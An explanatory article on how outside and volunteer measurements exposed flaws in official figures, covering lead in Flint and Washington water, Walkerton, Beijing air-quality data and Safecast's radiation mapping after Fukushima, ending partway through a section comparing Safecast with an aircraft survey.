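# Citizen science and outside laboratory tests that exposed failures in official data

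## How an official figure is made and where it can go wrong

Public bodies and regulated companies measure drinking water, air, radiation and vehicle exhaust, and laws and health advice rely on the results they publish. Other people sometimes measure the same thing and get a different result. In 2015 the city of Flint, Michigan, reported a lead level of 11 parts per billion (ppb) in its tap water, below the 15 ppb at which federal rules required action. That August, residents collected water samples from 268 homes. A university laboratory analysed them and found a comparable figure of 26.8 ppb.

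The city's 11 is an official figure, meaning a measurement or statistic that a public body or regulated company publishes or relies on as the record. The residents' 26.8 is an outside measurement, because the people who made it do not answer to the body whose figure they were checking. It is also a volunteer measurement, because members of the public took the samples. Since the early 2000s, outside measurements have cast doubt on official figures for lead in Washington's water, radiation around Fukushima and exhaust from Volkswagen's diesel cars. Some outside measurements have also been wrong.

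An official figure is produced in six stages: somebody chooses where to measure, takes the sample, runs the instrument, decides which readings to keep, reduces them to a summary and publishes it. Honest mistakes and dishonest acts are possible at every stage, so two figures for the same thing can differ even when nobody misreads an instrument.

### From the tap to the published number

Lead mostly enters water from the pipes and fittings close to the tap, so a city's lead figure depends heavily on which homes it samples. The riskiest homes tend to be those with a lead service line, a lead pipe that joins the house to the water main. The federal Lead and Copper Rule tells cities with such lines to take at least half their samples from homes that have them. *Evaluating Water Lead Levels During the Flint Water Crisis* (Pieper, Martin and colleagues, 2018) showed how much the choice of homes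 matters by drawing different groups of 30 from the same residents' survey. The lead figure averaged 18.2 ppb when no homes in the group had lead service lines, 31.2 ppb when half did, and 68.4 ppb when all did. A utility with poor records of its own pipes can unintentionally sample too many low-risk homes and report a low figure from accurate measurements.

The recorded sampling location can also be false. In Walkerton, Ontario, where contaminated water caused an outbreak of illness in May 2000, utility staff had for years filled bottles at the wells or at their own premises and labelled them as samples from the pipes that served the town. The Walkerton Inquiry's *The Role of the Public Utilities Commission Operators* records one employee's evidence that 99.9 per cent of the samples he labelled with a certain street address came from a tap at a well. Even careful laboratory analysis of those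 bottles could not show the quality of the water at that address.

The way a sample is taken can also make a figure wrong. Lead tests use a first-draw sample, the first litre from a tap after the water has stood in the pipes for at least six hours. The sample can miss lead that is normally there if the household flushes the tap beforehand or uses a bottle with a narrow neck, which makes people open the tap less, so the flow dislodges fewer particles. The Virginia Tech researchers who worked with Flint's residents warned of both problems in Flint Water Study's *Lead testing results for water sampled by residents* (2015).

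An official average for air pollution can be too low even if every reading is correct, because the air may be worse on days when the monitors are off. Many US air monitors run only one day in three, six or twelve, on a schedule that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) published in advance. Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite data to study the days in between and found significantly worse air on them. The average gap near one-day-in-six monitors was only 1.6 per cent, but it rose above 7 per cent where a county was close to breaching the legal limit, and it disappeared at sites whose monitor had closed for good. That pattern is hard to explain unless somebody was responding to the schedule. The EPA Office of Inspector General, the agency's internal watchdog, did its own analysis in *Evaluation of the EPA's Oversight of State and Local Ambient Air Monitoring* (2025).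 It found fine-particle pollution about 9 per cent higher near one-day-in-three monitors when they were off, got an inconclusive result for one-day-in-six monitors, and found no sign of malice at any specific site.

Staff at Southern Water, an English utility, predicted the dates of tests on treated sewage, which were supposed to be confidential, according to a penalty decision by Ofwat (2019), the economic regulator of water companies in England and Wales. They then stopped the outflow by carrying wastewater off in tankers or recirculating it inside the treatment works. When there was no flow to sample, the works counted as compliant under the rules. The company later reviewed 584 "no flow" events from 2010 to 2017 and rated 99 as very probably artificial and another 71 as probably artificial. For 2013–14, it had reported that five of 298 works failed. The corrected count was 11, or 12 with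 the less certain cases.

A measurement can come out low even when nobody is at fault. The US Geological Survey manual *Design, Analysis, and Interpretation of Field Quality-Control Data for Water-Sampling Projects* (Mueller, Schertz and colleagues, 2015) explains that some methods routinely recover less than the full amount of a substance, because part of it degrades before analysis, sticks to the container or escapes extraction. Someone can also write down a number without measuring anything. Walkerton's foreman visited a well on 13 and 14 May 2000, did not test the chlorine and entered false figures on the operating sheet. The Walkerton Inquiry concluded that a real test on those days would almost certainly have revealed the contamination.

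Someone then has to decide which readings count. Surveys commonly discard a few, and the Virginia Tech team threw out samples from homes that turned out not to be on Flint's water system. This can go wrong when the rules are vague, or when the person applying them has already seen the results. In *90th Percentile Lead & Copper Calculation* (2018), the Michigan Department of Environmental Quality, the state regulator, blamed unclear wording in the federal rule for many of the questions about how to validate samples. In 2015 the state had told Flint to drop two of its 71 samples, which moved the lead figure from above the limit to below it; the state denied altering the test, according to Michigan Public's *How dropping two of Flint's lead test numbers changed things* (2015).

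A dishonest official could use a technical rule as a pretext for removing a high reading, or switch the monitor off so that it never records one. Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, tested for shutdowns by checking whether local governments' monitors record less often on days when those same governments have issued air-quality alerts. They first applied the test to a monitor in Jersey City, New Jersey, that was suspected of having been shut down deliberately. A preliminary EPA screening, described by the EPA Office of Inspector General, found that 79 of 1,343 fine-particle monitors were offline more often on high-pollution days than on others. This result justifies a closer look at those sites, but it is weak evidence of intent because a screening of that size will flag some sites by chance.

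### The 90th percentile

US lead rules reduce all of a city's results to one number, the 90th percentile, which is the value that nine tenths of the results do not exceed. Suppose ten homes have these results in ppb, in order: 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 8, 18, 40. The 90th percentile is the ninth of the ten values, 18. That is above the action level, which was 15 ppb during the Flint crisis. A 90th percentile above the action level triggers duties to warn residents and treat the water.

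The eight lowest results could all be zero and the figure would still be 18. If the worst home were replaced with one that gives 2 ppb, the ninth value would become 8 and the city would pass, although the water in the other nine homes had not changed. This is why arguments about lead figures are so often about one or two homes. A city can also pass however high the top tenth of its results is, because changing the 40 to 4,000 would not change the figure.

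The calculation can also be wrong. A deputy director of Michigan's environment department told Michigan Public that the method was to drop the highest tenth of the results and average the rest. For these ten homes, that method would give 4.9 ppb instead of 18. Other summaries fail because the readings don't support them. In GAO's *Better Monitoring Techniques Are Needed To Assess The Quality Of Rivers*, the US Congress's auditors objected that monthly samples from one spot could not represent the rest of the same river, so the national reports based on them were unreliable. Official figures can also be falsified, as when Walkerton's utility sent false annual reports to the provincial environment ministry.

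The last stage is publication, where a true figure can mislead because of the claim that comes with it. Flint's residents heard that their water was safe to drink because it met the federal rule. But the rule exists to detect corrosion across a whole system and, as Pieper and colleagues point out, compliance does not guarantee that any particular tap is free of lead. Officials can also withhold a true figure. Walkerton's general manager learned that samples from 15 May 2000 showed heavy contamination but kept assuring health officials that the water was safe. The Walkerton Inquiry found that disclosure would have led to a boil-water advisory by 19 May and would probably have prevented 300 to 400 illnesses.

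Different failures call for different checks. If a reading is wrong, a second laboratory can find the error by analysing the same water. If a reading is correct but comes from an unrepresentative place or day, reanalysis will confirm it, and only measurements from other places or days will reveal the problem. If someone has withheld a correct figure, the quickest remedy is to obtain the document. Outside measurement is not always the best tool. Archived emails exposed Southern Water's artificial no-flows, and staff testimony confirmed Walkerton's false labels.

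### Blanks, known samples and fair comparisons

An outside measurement goes through the same six stages, so the people who make it have to show that their own readings are sound. They first calibrate the instrument by running solutions of known concentration through it to learn what signal each concentration, in ppb, produces.

A blank is water that should contain none of the substance being measured and goes through the same bottles, handling and analysis as the real samples. If the blank reads 3 ppb, a sample that reads 4 is nearly useless. Samples of known concentration can also reveal readings that are too low. An analyst can run a prepared reference sample, or "spike" a real one by adding a known amount. If the spike adds 10 ppb and the reading rises by only 8, the method is recovering 80 per cent and the other results are probably low too. Replicates, two samples as nearly identical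 as possible, show how much the results vary by chance. The Virginia Tech laboratory ran blanks and spikes after every 10 to 15 Flint samples.

The US Geological Survey learned from outside researchers the value of blanks, samples of clean water used to detect contamination. In *Inadequacy of NASQAN Data for Assessing Metal Trends in the Nation's Rivers*, Windom, Byrd and colleagues reported considerably lower levels of dissolved cadmium, copper, lead and zinc in east coast rivers than the Survey's national network had found at similar places and times. Mueller and colleagues acknowledge that contamination in the field at least partly caused the errors in the Survey's trace-metal data, and that a lack of routine field checks at first made the cause hard to trace. Nobody had falsified the data, and the errors made the rivers look more polluted than they were.

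Even when official and independent readings are both accurate, a fair comparison requires the same kind of sample and the same statistic. It also requires either the same sampling pool or a clear account of how the pools differ. In the Flint residents' survey, the 90th percentile was 26.8 ppb in the first litre, 11.3 after the tap had run for about a minute, and 6.6 after about three minutes. Anyone who compared the 11.3 with the city's 11 would have concluded that the residents had confirmed the official figure.

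Flint Water Study (2016) reported a 90th percentile lead level of 4.1 ppb in first-draw samples from Detroit, nearly double the official 2.3 ppb. But the researchers had selected homes for their age, without confirming which had lead service lines, and the official figure was from a 2014 report. Both figures are also far below the federal action level of 15 ppb, so the fair reading is that they broadly agree.

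### What makes a measurement "outside"

A group's independence depends on who takes the readings, who pays for them, who supplies the instrument, which laboratory is used and who controls publication. It can be independent in some of these respects but not others. If volunteers borrow an instrument, its owner's calibration errors will affect their readings, and a commercial laboratory may earn most of its income from the utilities whose figures it is helping to check.

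The best evidence on how auditors' pay affects the figures they report comes from an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants hire and pay the auditors who measure their pollution. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) randomly assigned half of 473 plants to a new system. Under this system, plants could not choose their auditor, a central fund paid auditors a flat fee, and a technical agency made unannounced repeat measurements for a random fifth of visits. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on their accuracy.

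Under the old system, 29 per cent of audits falsely reported a reading as within the limit, and many of the false readings were just below it. Auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter, but Duflo and colleagues found that the true share was 59 per cent. The new system cut false reports of compliance by 80 per cent, and the plants then polluted less. Because all the changes were introduced together, the researchers cannot isolate the effect of who pays. Differences in honesty between auditors are unlikely to explain the result, because it held when the researchers compared the same auditors' work under both systems.

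Few projects are independent in all five respects, partly because laboratory work is expensive and the bodies that can fund it are often the ones under scrutiny. The first round of the Flint survey came close. Residents took the samples, and the Virginia Tech team paid from its own discretionary funds, used its own laboratory and published the results on its own website. The EPA, which had openly criticised that round, then paid for the next three. Each of the five respects should therefore be checked separately, though the EPA's funding is no reason to disbelieve the later rounds.

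### The selection problem

An outside measurement becomes famous when it contradicts an official figure and turns out to be right. The Detroit result is hardly known. By August 2017 the Flint team's own 90th percentile had fallen to 7.9 ppb, in line with the state's results. This got little attention, and some of it came from activists who attacked the team because they disliked the news of improvement. Tests that find nothing often go unpublished, and people tend to forget false alarms once they are corrected. Suppose 200 groups test their water, and ten find a real problem, ten raise a false alarm and the rest find nothing. People who remember only the ten successes will think outsiders are never wrong.

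The famous cases can show that outsiders are sometimes right and how they came to be right, but not how often this happens. They also cannot show how often official figures are wrong, because people mostly test where they already suspect a problem.

Estimating how often data are unreliable requires cases that nobody chose for their results. The repeat measurements in Gujarat meet this condition. So does the EPA Office of Inspector General's screening of 877 fine-particle monitoring sites, which found that average air quality was worse at about 20 per cent of them when the monitors were off. Both studies measured the reliability of official data, but neither involved volunteers, so they don't show how often volunteers' data are unreliable.

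## Lead in Washington and smog in Beijing, 2001 to 2013

Washington's water utility found high levels of lead in its customers' tap water, but a later federal report on lead in children's blood gave false reassurance. Beijing published an air quality index that left out the most harmful particles, which a monitor at the US embassy measured.

### How lead got into Washington's water

The US Army Corps of Engineers treats Washington's water, and a utility then called the District of Columbia Water and Sewer Authority delivered it to about 130,000 homes. Adler (2004), in *Lead*, reported that 18 per cent of these homes, or more than 23,000, had lead service lines. In 2000 the Corps replaced its usual disinfectant, chlorine, with chloramine, a compound of chlorine and ammonia that forms fewer harmful by-products.

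A mineral crust builds up inside an old lead pipe and keeps most of the metal away from the water. In Washington, chlorine, a strong oxidant, had turned much of this crust into lead dioxide, which hardly dissolves. When chloramine, a weaker oxidant, replaced the chlorine, the lead dioxide changed into compounds that dissolve more easily, and lead that had been stuck to the pipe walls for years went into the water. According to *Out of Plumb*, changes in treatment have destabilised pipe crusts in other US water systems too.

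The utility knew by late 2001 that lead was above the 15 ppb limit and told the EPA in August 2002, according to GAO's *Lead in Tap Water* (2011). Most residents seem to have learned of it on 31 January 2004, when the Washington Post reported that more than 4,000 homes, two thirds of those tested, had lead above 15 ppb. Hundreds of homes were above 300 ppb, and a few homes and one school were above 5,000 ppb.

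*Preventing Harm* (2010), the record of a hearing by the House Committee on Science and Technology, describes the newspaper story as the first the public had heard of the results, but GAO found that the utility had sent out notices and brochures and held public meetings from 2002. The information was available, but the notices evidently did not convey how serious the problem was.

The Corps added a corrosion inhibitor in August 2004. Results published the following January were still above the limit, GAO reported in 2005.

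### The 2004 report on children's blood

In February 2004 the city's health department asked the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency, whether the water had harmed anyone. CDC published its answer six weeks later, using a "level of concern" for children of 10 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood (µg/dL), the level at which health officials were supposed to act. CDC also said that no level was known to be safe.

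In the report's first analysis, researchers examined 84,929 blood test results from 1998 to 2003. The share of high results had been falling across the city, but after 2000 the fall slowed in homes with lead service lines. In 2003, 7.6 per cent of tests from those homes were at or above 10 µg/dL, compared with 2.8 per cent from other homes. For the second analysis, officials tested 201 people from 98 homes that had more than 300 ppb of lead in their water. None had blood lead above the level of concern.

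A sentence in the report's editorial note conflated the two analyses. It said that lead in the water had contributed to a small increase in blood lead, but that "no children were identified" at or above 10 µg/dL, even in the homes with the most lead. CDC officials later acknowledged to GAO that this was true only of the second analysis.

In the report, CDC repeated the health department's warning that young children and pregnant or breast-feeding women should not drink unfiltered tap water, but others used the reassuring sentence instead. An official fact sheet in the EPA archive told residents that people with high lead in their water "did not have elevated blood lead levels". Officials elsewhere cited the report to play down lead in their own cities' water. Mary Jean Brown, who led CDC's lead programme and was the report's main author, noted in an email that a day had finally passed without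 a Washington Post story on the subject, and added, "I guess that means it worked."

The second analysis could not have supported the claim even if every blood test had been accurate. After a person stops taking in lead, their blood lead level falls by roughly half in a month, although lead stored in the bones slows the fall after a long exposure. A child who had 14 µg/dL in January and then switched to bottled water could therefore be below 10 by the end of February. Officials took the blood after the newspaper story, when people in the worst homes had good reason to have stopped drinking tap water.

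Marc Edwards, an environmental engineer at Virginia Tech who later worked with Flint's residents, obtained a spreadsheet from the study and testified that three quarters of the participants had been drinking bottled water for weeks or longer. Only 17 of the 201 participants were under six, the age group most at risk. The House Committee on Science and Technology also found that the researchers had dropped at least one child with a high result, apparently because the child had not lived in the home for long. The published report mentioned neither the bottled water nor the dropped child.

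The same timing problem affects a larger survey by the city. *Elevated Lead in Drinking Water in Washington, DC, 2003–2004* (Guidotti, Calhoun and colleagues, 2007) describes the screening of 6,834 residents, which began three days after the Post story and ran until the end of July. Of the 2,342 children aged six months to six years, 65 had high blood lead, or just under 3 per cent. The screening was useful for finding children who needed help in 2004, but it provides little evidence of how many had been over the threshold in 2002.

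### Looking at infants instead of the whole city

In 2005 Edwards began filing freedom of information requests for the data behind the CDC report. CDC took nearly four years to release 108 pages in response to the first request it received. In the meantime Edwards found another source, the blood test records of Children's National Medical Center, a Washington hospital. The records covered more than 28,000 children, according to EWG, an environmental campaign group.

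In 2009, Edwards, Triantafyllidou and Best published *Elevated Blood Lead in Young Children Due to Lead-Contaminated Drinking Water*, an outside analysis of existing blood tests. Their approach differed from CDC's mainly in that they looked separately at children up to about 16 months old and divided the city into neighbourhoods by the risk of high lead in the water. They separated out the youngest children because infants drink a lot of water for their weight, especially if their parents mix formula with it.

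These choices matter because a citywide total can hide harm to a small group. Suppose a city tests 1,000 children, 100 of them infants. Over three years, the number of infants with blood lead above 10 µg/dL rises from one to four because of lead in the water, while the number of older children above that level falls from 40 to 30 because there is less lead paint in their homes. The citywide total falls from 41 to 34, which looks like an improvement.

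In Washington, the share of the youngest children with blood lead of at least 10 µg/dL was more than four times as high in 2001–03 as in 2000. This share rose and fell with the 90th percentile for lead in the city's water, which accounted statistically for about 81 per cent of the variation between 2000 and 2007. Edwards and colleagues found no strong citywide relationship for all children up to 30 months, but in the high-risk neighbourhoods the share with high blood lead was 2.4 times as high in 2003 as in 2000, while it fell in the low-risk neighbourhoods.

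The study was limited because the researchers did not know how much lead was in each child's own water. A correlation over eight years could also partly reflect something else that changed at the same time, and a single hospital's patients are not a random sample of the city. But any other cause would have to raise blood lead mostly in infants and mostly in the neighbourhoods with bad water, at a time when blood lead was falling nationally.

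According to EWG, Dana Best, a paediatrician who co-wrote the study, told the Washington Post that a child might have lost three or four IQ points in the worst case. Edwards told Congress that the water had pushed hundreds of children, and possibly thousands, above the level of concern.

### The missing tests and the congressional inquiry

The first CDC analysis was missing many test results from 2003. The city's health department had a large backlog of results to enter in its database. In April 2004 it moved to a new system and collected the results again from the laboratories, so by 2005 the city had much more complete records. CDC did not ask for them until years later.

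Investigators for a House subcommittee wrote to all seven laboratories that had tested Washington's children. CDC's records showed 315 children with high blood lead in 2002 and 2003. The laboratories' records showed at least 949, and the city's new database showed 963.

In May 2010 the subcommittee's majority staff published *A Public Health Tragedy*, which concluded that CDC had based its report on flawed and incomplete data, and that Brown had known of important problems before publication but had not told the co-authors or CDC's leadership. The staff called the agency's claims "scientifically indefensible", according to a Washington Post story reproduced in SEJ's *CDC Misled District Residents About Lead Levels in Water, House Probe Finds*. Edwards said at the hearing that he suspected some of the blood data for the 201 residents had never existed. The subcommittee's published summary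 does not go that far, but it does report that none of the agencies involved could find the raw data, and that the one surviving spreadsheet included tests dated after the study had ended.

CDC replied that the missing tests made no difference to its findings. *Examining the Effect of Previously Missing Blood Lead Surveillance Data*, which CDC published the day after it released its full reanalysis, includes 23,686 tests from 2003, up from the original 9,765. The table shows the results for homes whose pipe type was known.

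| Tests from 2003 at or above 10 µg/dL | Data used in 2004 | All known tests |
|---|---|---|
| Homes with a lead service line | 7.6% | 6.8% |
| Homes without one | 2.8% | 2.3% |

I think both sides were right about the part they chose to discuss.

Adding the missing records tripled the known number of children with high blood lead but slightly lowered the percentages, because many of the missing results were normal. The gap between the two kinds of home remained and grew a little in relative terms. Edwards rightly objected that CDC had corrected only the data for 2003, not earlier years, which made any comparison over time meaningless. This does not affect the comparison between homes within 2003.

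The reanalysis was also internal to CDC. Brown, Blanton and Sinks, who wrote *Examining the Effect of Previously Missing Blood Lead Level (BPb) Surveillance Data*, all worked for the agency, and Brown had been the main author of the original report. Robin Ikeda, the CDC deputy director who testified at the hearing, said that outside experts had reviewed the work.

CDC conceded more about how it had presented its findings, calling the sentence in the editorial note "misleading" because children in homes with lead pipes had been more than twice as likely as others to have high blood lead. A month later, in *Limitations Inherent to a Cross-Sectional Assessment of Blood Lead Levels*, the agency warned readers not to use the study of 201 residents, as people had been doing since 2004, to judge what lead in water had done to Washington's children or to decide what level of lead in water was safe.

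GAO found that a CDC official had already asked the utility in February 2008 to fix a fact sheet that misrepresented the report, and that CDC had to ask again in April 2009. GAO recommended that CDC publish an overview of what was known about lead in tap water, and CDC later issued one, Brown and Margolis's *Lead in Drinking Water and Human Blood Lead Levels*.

The delay mattered because the city was still making decisions about its pipes. The utility spent about $100 million replacing the public part of thousands of lead service lines, leaving the private part in the ground. CDC's preliminary data showed that this did not lower children's blood lead and might raise it. Edwards testified that CDC had such data in late 2007 but did not publish a warning until February 2009. CDC says it notified the EPA, the city and others when the preliminary findings became known. The utility's water results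 from this period are weak evidence of how safe the water was, because from 2005 it had households flush their taps the night before sampling, which can hide lead.

### Two figures for Beijing's air

In 2008 the US embassy in Beijing installed an air monitor and began posting its readings on Twitter every hour. The readings were for embassy staff and other Americans, but anyone could see them. The embassy often rated the air unhealthy or hazardous on days when the city's index was much milder. Much of the gap had a more innocent explanation, but many people concluded that the city was lying.

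The embassy measured PM2.5, particles no more than 2.5 micrometres across, which are small enough to get deep into the lungs. Until 2012 the city's index used sulphur dioxide, nitrogen dioxide and PM10, which includes all particles up to 10 micrometres across and so a lot of coarse dust. A day with little dust but a lot of fine smoke could look tolerable on the index.

The city reported a daily average and the embassy an hourly reading. If PM2.5 is at 300 micrograms per cubic metre (µg/m³) for six hours and at 60 for the other 18, the average for the day is 120. The US index of the time classed an hour at 300 as "hazardous" and a day at 120 as "unhealthy", two categories lower. The index was designed for daily averages, so applying it to single hours made the worst hours look worse than its designers had intended.

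The two countries also converted concentrations into index values differently. Under the index that China adopted in 2012, a PM2.5 concentration of 75 µg/m³ scores 100, the top of the range for acceptable air. The same concentration scored about 160 on the US index in 2013 and counted as "unhealthy". Finally, the embassy had one monitor in one district, while the city averaged readings from several stations. Wu Xiaoqing, a Chinese vice-minister for environmental protection, cited the embassy's reliance on a single monitor in June 2012 when he called on foreign missions to stop publishing readings.

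Even so, Beijing's fine-particle pollution was real. The embassy's readings showed a danger that the city's index did not cover, so residents who relied on the index had no way to learn of it.

There is also good evidence that the city misreported the pollution it did cover. Officials were judged partly on the number of "blue sky days", when the index was 100 or lower. Stoerk (2016), in *Statistical Corruption in Beijing's Air Quality Data Has Likely Ended in 2012*, found suspiciously many official results just below that threshold and suspiciously few just above it. The embassy's data had no such pattern.

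Stoerk then tested the data against Benford's law, under which about 30 per cent of the numbers in many natural data sets start with a 1 and fewer than 5 per cent with a 9. Altered numbers often break this pattern. The city's data fitted it poorly until the end of 2012 and closely from 2013, while the fit of the embassy's data did not change. The city changed its measurement method at the same time, which could explain some of the improvement. The bunching of results just below 100 is harder to explain without manipulation.

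From January 2013 Beijing published hourly PM2.5 readings from stations across the city, which allowed a like-for-like comparison with US readings. *PM2.5 Data Reliability, Consistency, and Air Quality Assessment in Five Chinese Cities* (Liang and colleagues, 2016) compared three years of readings from US diplomatic posts with those from nearby government stations in Beijing and four other cities. The two sets of readings were highly consistent. This is evidence that the new official data were sound near the US monitors, but it doesn't show that the older data were.

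### What happened when China automated its monitors

Before the reform, local officials collected pollution readings and passed them up to the central government, which used them to judge those same officials. The new stations sent readings to the central government automatically, in real time. Cities switched to the new stations on different dates, so researchers could check whether each city's reported pollution jumped when it switched.

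Greenstone, He and colleagues (2022), in *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, used 654 regression discontinuity designs, which compare results just before and just after a cut-off, here the day of automation. Weather and factory output change from week to week, but there is no reason for the air to become much dirtier on the day a city connects its monitors to Beijing, let alone in one city after another on different dates.

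Reported PM10 rose by 35 per cent immediately after automation and remained higher. If the automated readings were correct, the earlier ones had been about a quarter too low on average. The increase tended to be larger in poorer cities and in more polluted ones. Online searches for face masks and air filters also rose after the switch, which suggests people had been protecting themselves too little because they believed the old figures.

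The jump is an average across many cities, so it does not show how far off Beijing's own figures were. Some of it may also be due to new instruments reading differently from old ones. But instrument differences alone would not obviously produce larger jumps in dirtier cities, where officials had more reason to under-report pollution. Given this pattern and the bunching below 100 in Beijing, deliberate under-reporting is the most likely explanation for a good part of the increase.

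### The embassy monitors' effect and their shutdown

The US State Department later installed monitors at embassies and consulates around the world, expanding rapidly from 2015. In *US Embassy Air Quality Tweets Led to Global Health Benefits*, Jha and La Nauze (2022) asked whether publishing the readings made the air cleaner. They used satellite estimates of PM2.5, which go back to years before the first embassy monitor, and made use of cities getting their monitors at different times.

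PM2.5 fell by an average of 2 to 4 µg/m³ after a U.S. embassy installed a monitor, according to AIChE's *Real-Time Air Quality Monitoring Linked to Drop in Pollution* (2022). The University of Queensland, where La Nauze worked, put the yearly health benefit in the median city at A$171 million. CREA's *U.S. embassy AQ data halt* gives a larger estimate of US$465 million and 895 avoided deaths, but it assumes that the whole city benefits. The estimated monetary benefit therefore depends heavily on how far from the embassy the improvement extends.

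The State Department did not choose at random which cities got monitors first. If it tended to install them where public concern about smog was already growing, some of the improvement might have happened anyway. The study also cannot show exactly who acted on the readings. Burke, an economist quoted by Schoenberger, thought greater awareness had presumably pushed local officials to act. He also pointed out that the monitors paid for themselves, because cleaner air reduced the hardship pay the department owed its diplomats.

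In March 2025 the State Department stopped sharing the readings with the public, citing a lack of funds. A spokesperson said the department was evaluating other ways to transmit the data. CREA, an air pollution research organisation, calls the halt an indefinite pause, while Cromar and Lazrak write in *The Essential Role of Air Quality Monitoring at U.S. Embassies and Consulates* that the department has discontinued public reporting.

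Beijing's residents still have the city's hourly PM2.5 readings, but they have lost an independent source to compare them with. The loss is greater in countries where the US embassy had the only reliable monitor. According to CREA, people in some of these countries now have no air quality data.

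## Volunteer radiation mapping in Fukushima from 2011

After the accident at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in March 2011, people in north-eastern Japan had few radiation measurements for the places where they lived. Volunteers built their own instruments and took many of the missing measurements. Their readings mostly agreed with the government's where the two overlapped, and the arguments that followed were mainly about where the government measured and how it presented the results.

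### What residents could learn in March 2011

On 11 March 2011, a magnitude 9.0 earthquake and the tsunami it caused knocked out cooling at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, and three reactors melted down. Explosions over the following days scattered radioactive particles across the region. Wind, rain and snow affected where the particles landed, so distance from the plant was a poor guide to the danger. Iitate, a village about 40 kilometres away, received heavy fallout, while some places much closer received little.

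Residents needed to know the dose rate, the radiation a person receives per hour at a particular place. The usual unit is the microsievert per hour (µSv/h), and the natural background in Japan is roughly 0.05 µSv/h. The disaster had disabled nearly all the fixed monitors around the plant, and teams with portable instruments could visit only a few places a day.

Japan also had a computer system, SPEEDI, for forecasting where a radioactive plume would go. Forecasting doses required a figure for how much the plant was releasing, but the system that should have supplied it had lost its data from the reactors. Officials instead ran SPEEDI with an assumed release, which can show a plume's direction and shape but not its strength. They published no results until 23 March.

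An independent commission set up by Japan's parliament, the Diet, reported in 2012 that some residents had fled into areas with high radiation because nobody gave them the monitoring results, and had then waited until April for an order to leave. But it considered the forecasts too uncertain to have guided the first evacuation orders. Publishing the forecasts promptly might therefore have helped less than many residents later believed, though it would have warned them that the plume was not spreading evenly in all directions.

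Within days of the accident, people were sharing radiation data online. Abe (2014) reports in *Safecast or the Production of Collective Intelligence on Radiation Risks after 3.11* that somebody was broadcasting Geiger counter readings by 13 March, and that a physicist started a website on 17 March to collect the available data. The science ministry, which was responsible for much of the official monitoring, was slower to put a map online. Experts also gave contradictory advice. One professor told people in Fukushima that radiation would not affect those who smiled, while another academic urged the government to evacuate the whole prefecture.

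Safecast, which became the best known of the volunteer groups, originally planned only to gather existing radiation readings on one website. Its members soon found that there were too few official readings, according to The Japan Times (2018). They attached a home-made Geiger counter to the side of a car, drove around Fukushima and found very different levels from one street to the next. The government was issuing averages for whole cities, which could be correct but of little use to a family deciding whether a child could walk to school.

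### How Safecast measures radiation

Two of Safecast's founders, Sean Bonner and Joi Ito, had been organising a conference on start-ups and the internet for April 2011. Bonner (2026) recalls in *Safecast* that they changed its theme to what participants could do to help, and that the plan for Safecast came out of that week. A third founder, Pieter Franken, was already in Tokyo.

A Geiger counter contains a gas-filled tube that produces an electrical pulse each time it detects a particle or ray. Safecast's instrument, the bGeigie, combines such a tube with a GPS receiver and a memory card. A volunteer attaches the bGeigie to the outside of a car, and it saves the count, time and position every five seconds during the drive. Safecast divides counts per minute (CPM) by 334 to get a dose rate in microsieverts per hour (µSv/h), so 97 CPM becomes 0.29 µSv/h.

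The divisor suits the gamma rays from caesium-137, one of the two forms of caesium that caused most of the lasting contamination. A Geiger tube counts rays without measuring their energy, so the divisor is less accurate for other mixtures of radioactive substances.

Radioactive decay is random, so even a perfect counter gives varying results. The typical variation is about the square root of the count. At 0.29 µSv/h, the tube registers about eight pulses in five seconds, give or take about a third, and about 97 in a minute, give or take about a tenth. The bGeigie reduces this variation by adding up the pulses from the previous minute, but a car travelling at 40 kilometres per hour covers about 670 metres in that time. The readings therefore blur small hot spots, and volunteers have to stop or walk to find them.

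Readings also depend on how a volunteer handles the counter. Caesium emits both beta particles and gamma rays, and the counter's plastic case blocks the beta particles. If someone takes the counter out of its case and holds it close to contaminated ground, the count can rise several times over although the dose rate has not changed. This is a good way to find contamination, but dividing the count by 334 to get a dose rate would give a badly exaggerated figure. Safecast has separate rules for submitting such readings, according to its *About Calibration and the bGeigie Nano*.

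The manufacturer tests the electronics of every high-voltage board, and laboratories in Japan, Germany and the United States have tested the current model, the bGeigie Nano. Safecast stores the original counts and converts them to dose rates only when it displays them. If the conversion factor turns out to be wrong, anyone can recalculate the whole data set without repeating the drives.

Volunteers upload their files with the identity of the device, and a person checks the data before approving them. Brown (2016), a member of the group, defends this step in the presentation *Safecast*, arguing that software sometimes cannot replace human judgement. Safecast can also compare the results of two volunteers who have driven along the same road. If the results differ greatly, other members examine the data or contact the person who took the readings, according to *Establishing Trust in Crowdsourced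 Data* (2025).

Overlapping drives can expose a broken or badly mounted counter, but not an error that every bGeigie shares, such as a wrong divisor, because the readings would all be wrong in the same way and still agree. Finding such an error requires a different kind of instrument. Safecast has made outside checks easier by publishing its designs and putting its data in the public domain, so researchers can use the data without asking permission.

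Safecast describes itself as "pro data", neither for nor against nuclear power. Abe accepts that its openness is valuable but doubts that its results are politically neutral, because somebody still decides how to present them. Safecast sorts its readings into coloured bands on a map. In 2012, Fukushima Prefecture used some of the same data to make its own map. The prefecture's map showed a single reading for Los Angeles, while Safecast's showed more varied readings there.

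The volunteers' coverage is extensive but uneven. Brown, Franken and colleagues (2017) report in *The Safecast Report* that by August 2017 volunteers had collected more than 75 million readings and driven along almost every major road in Japan. They estimate that around 3,000 people had taken part, but in 2016 the most active tenth of uploaders had supplied 90 per cent of the data. In Okuma, one of the towns where the plant stands, Abe counted 538,439 readings up to November 2012, but none in several months. Nobody assigns volunteers a route or a date, so a gap on the map may only mean that nobody drove there.

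### Comparing the volunteers with an aircraft survey

US aircraft had surveyed the region soon after the accident, which provided an independent check. They carried large crystals of sodium iodide, which give off a flash of light when a gamma ray hits them. The NNSA, the US nuclear security agency, later published data from flights between 2 April and 9 May 2011.

*Validating Safecast Data* (Coletti, Hultquist and colleagues, 2017) compared the aircraft measurements with Safecast readings from the same period. The volunteers varied in technical skill, had assembled their instruments by hand and might not have used them properly, but the two data sets were highly correlated. The aircraft's values were generally higher.

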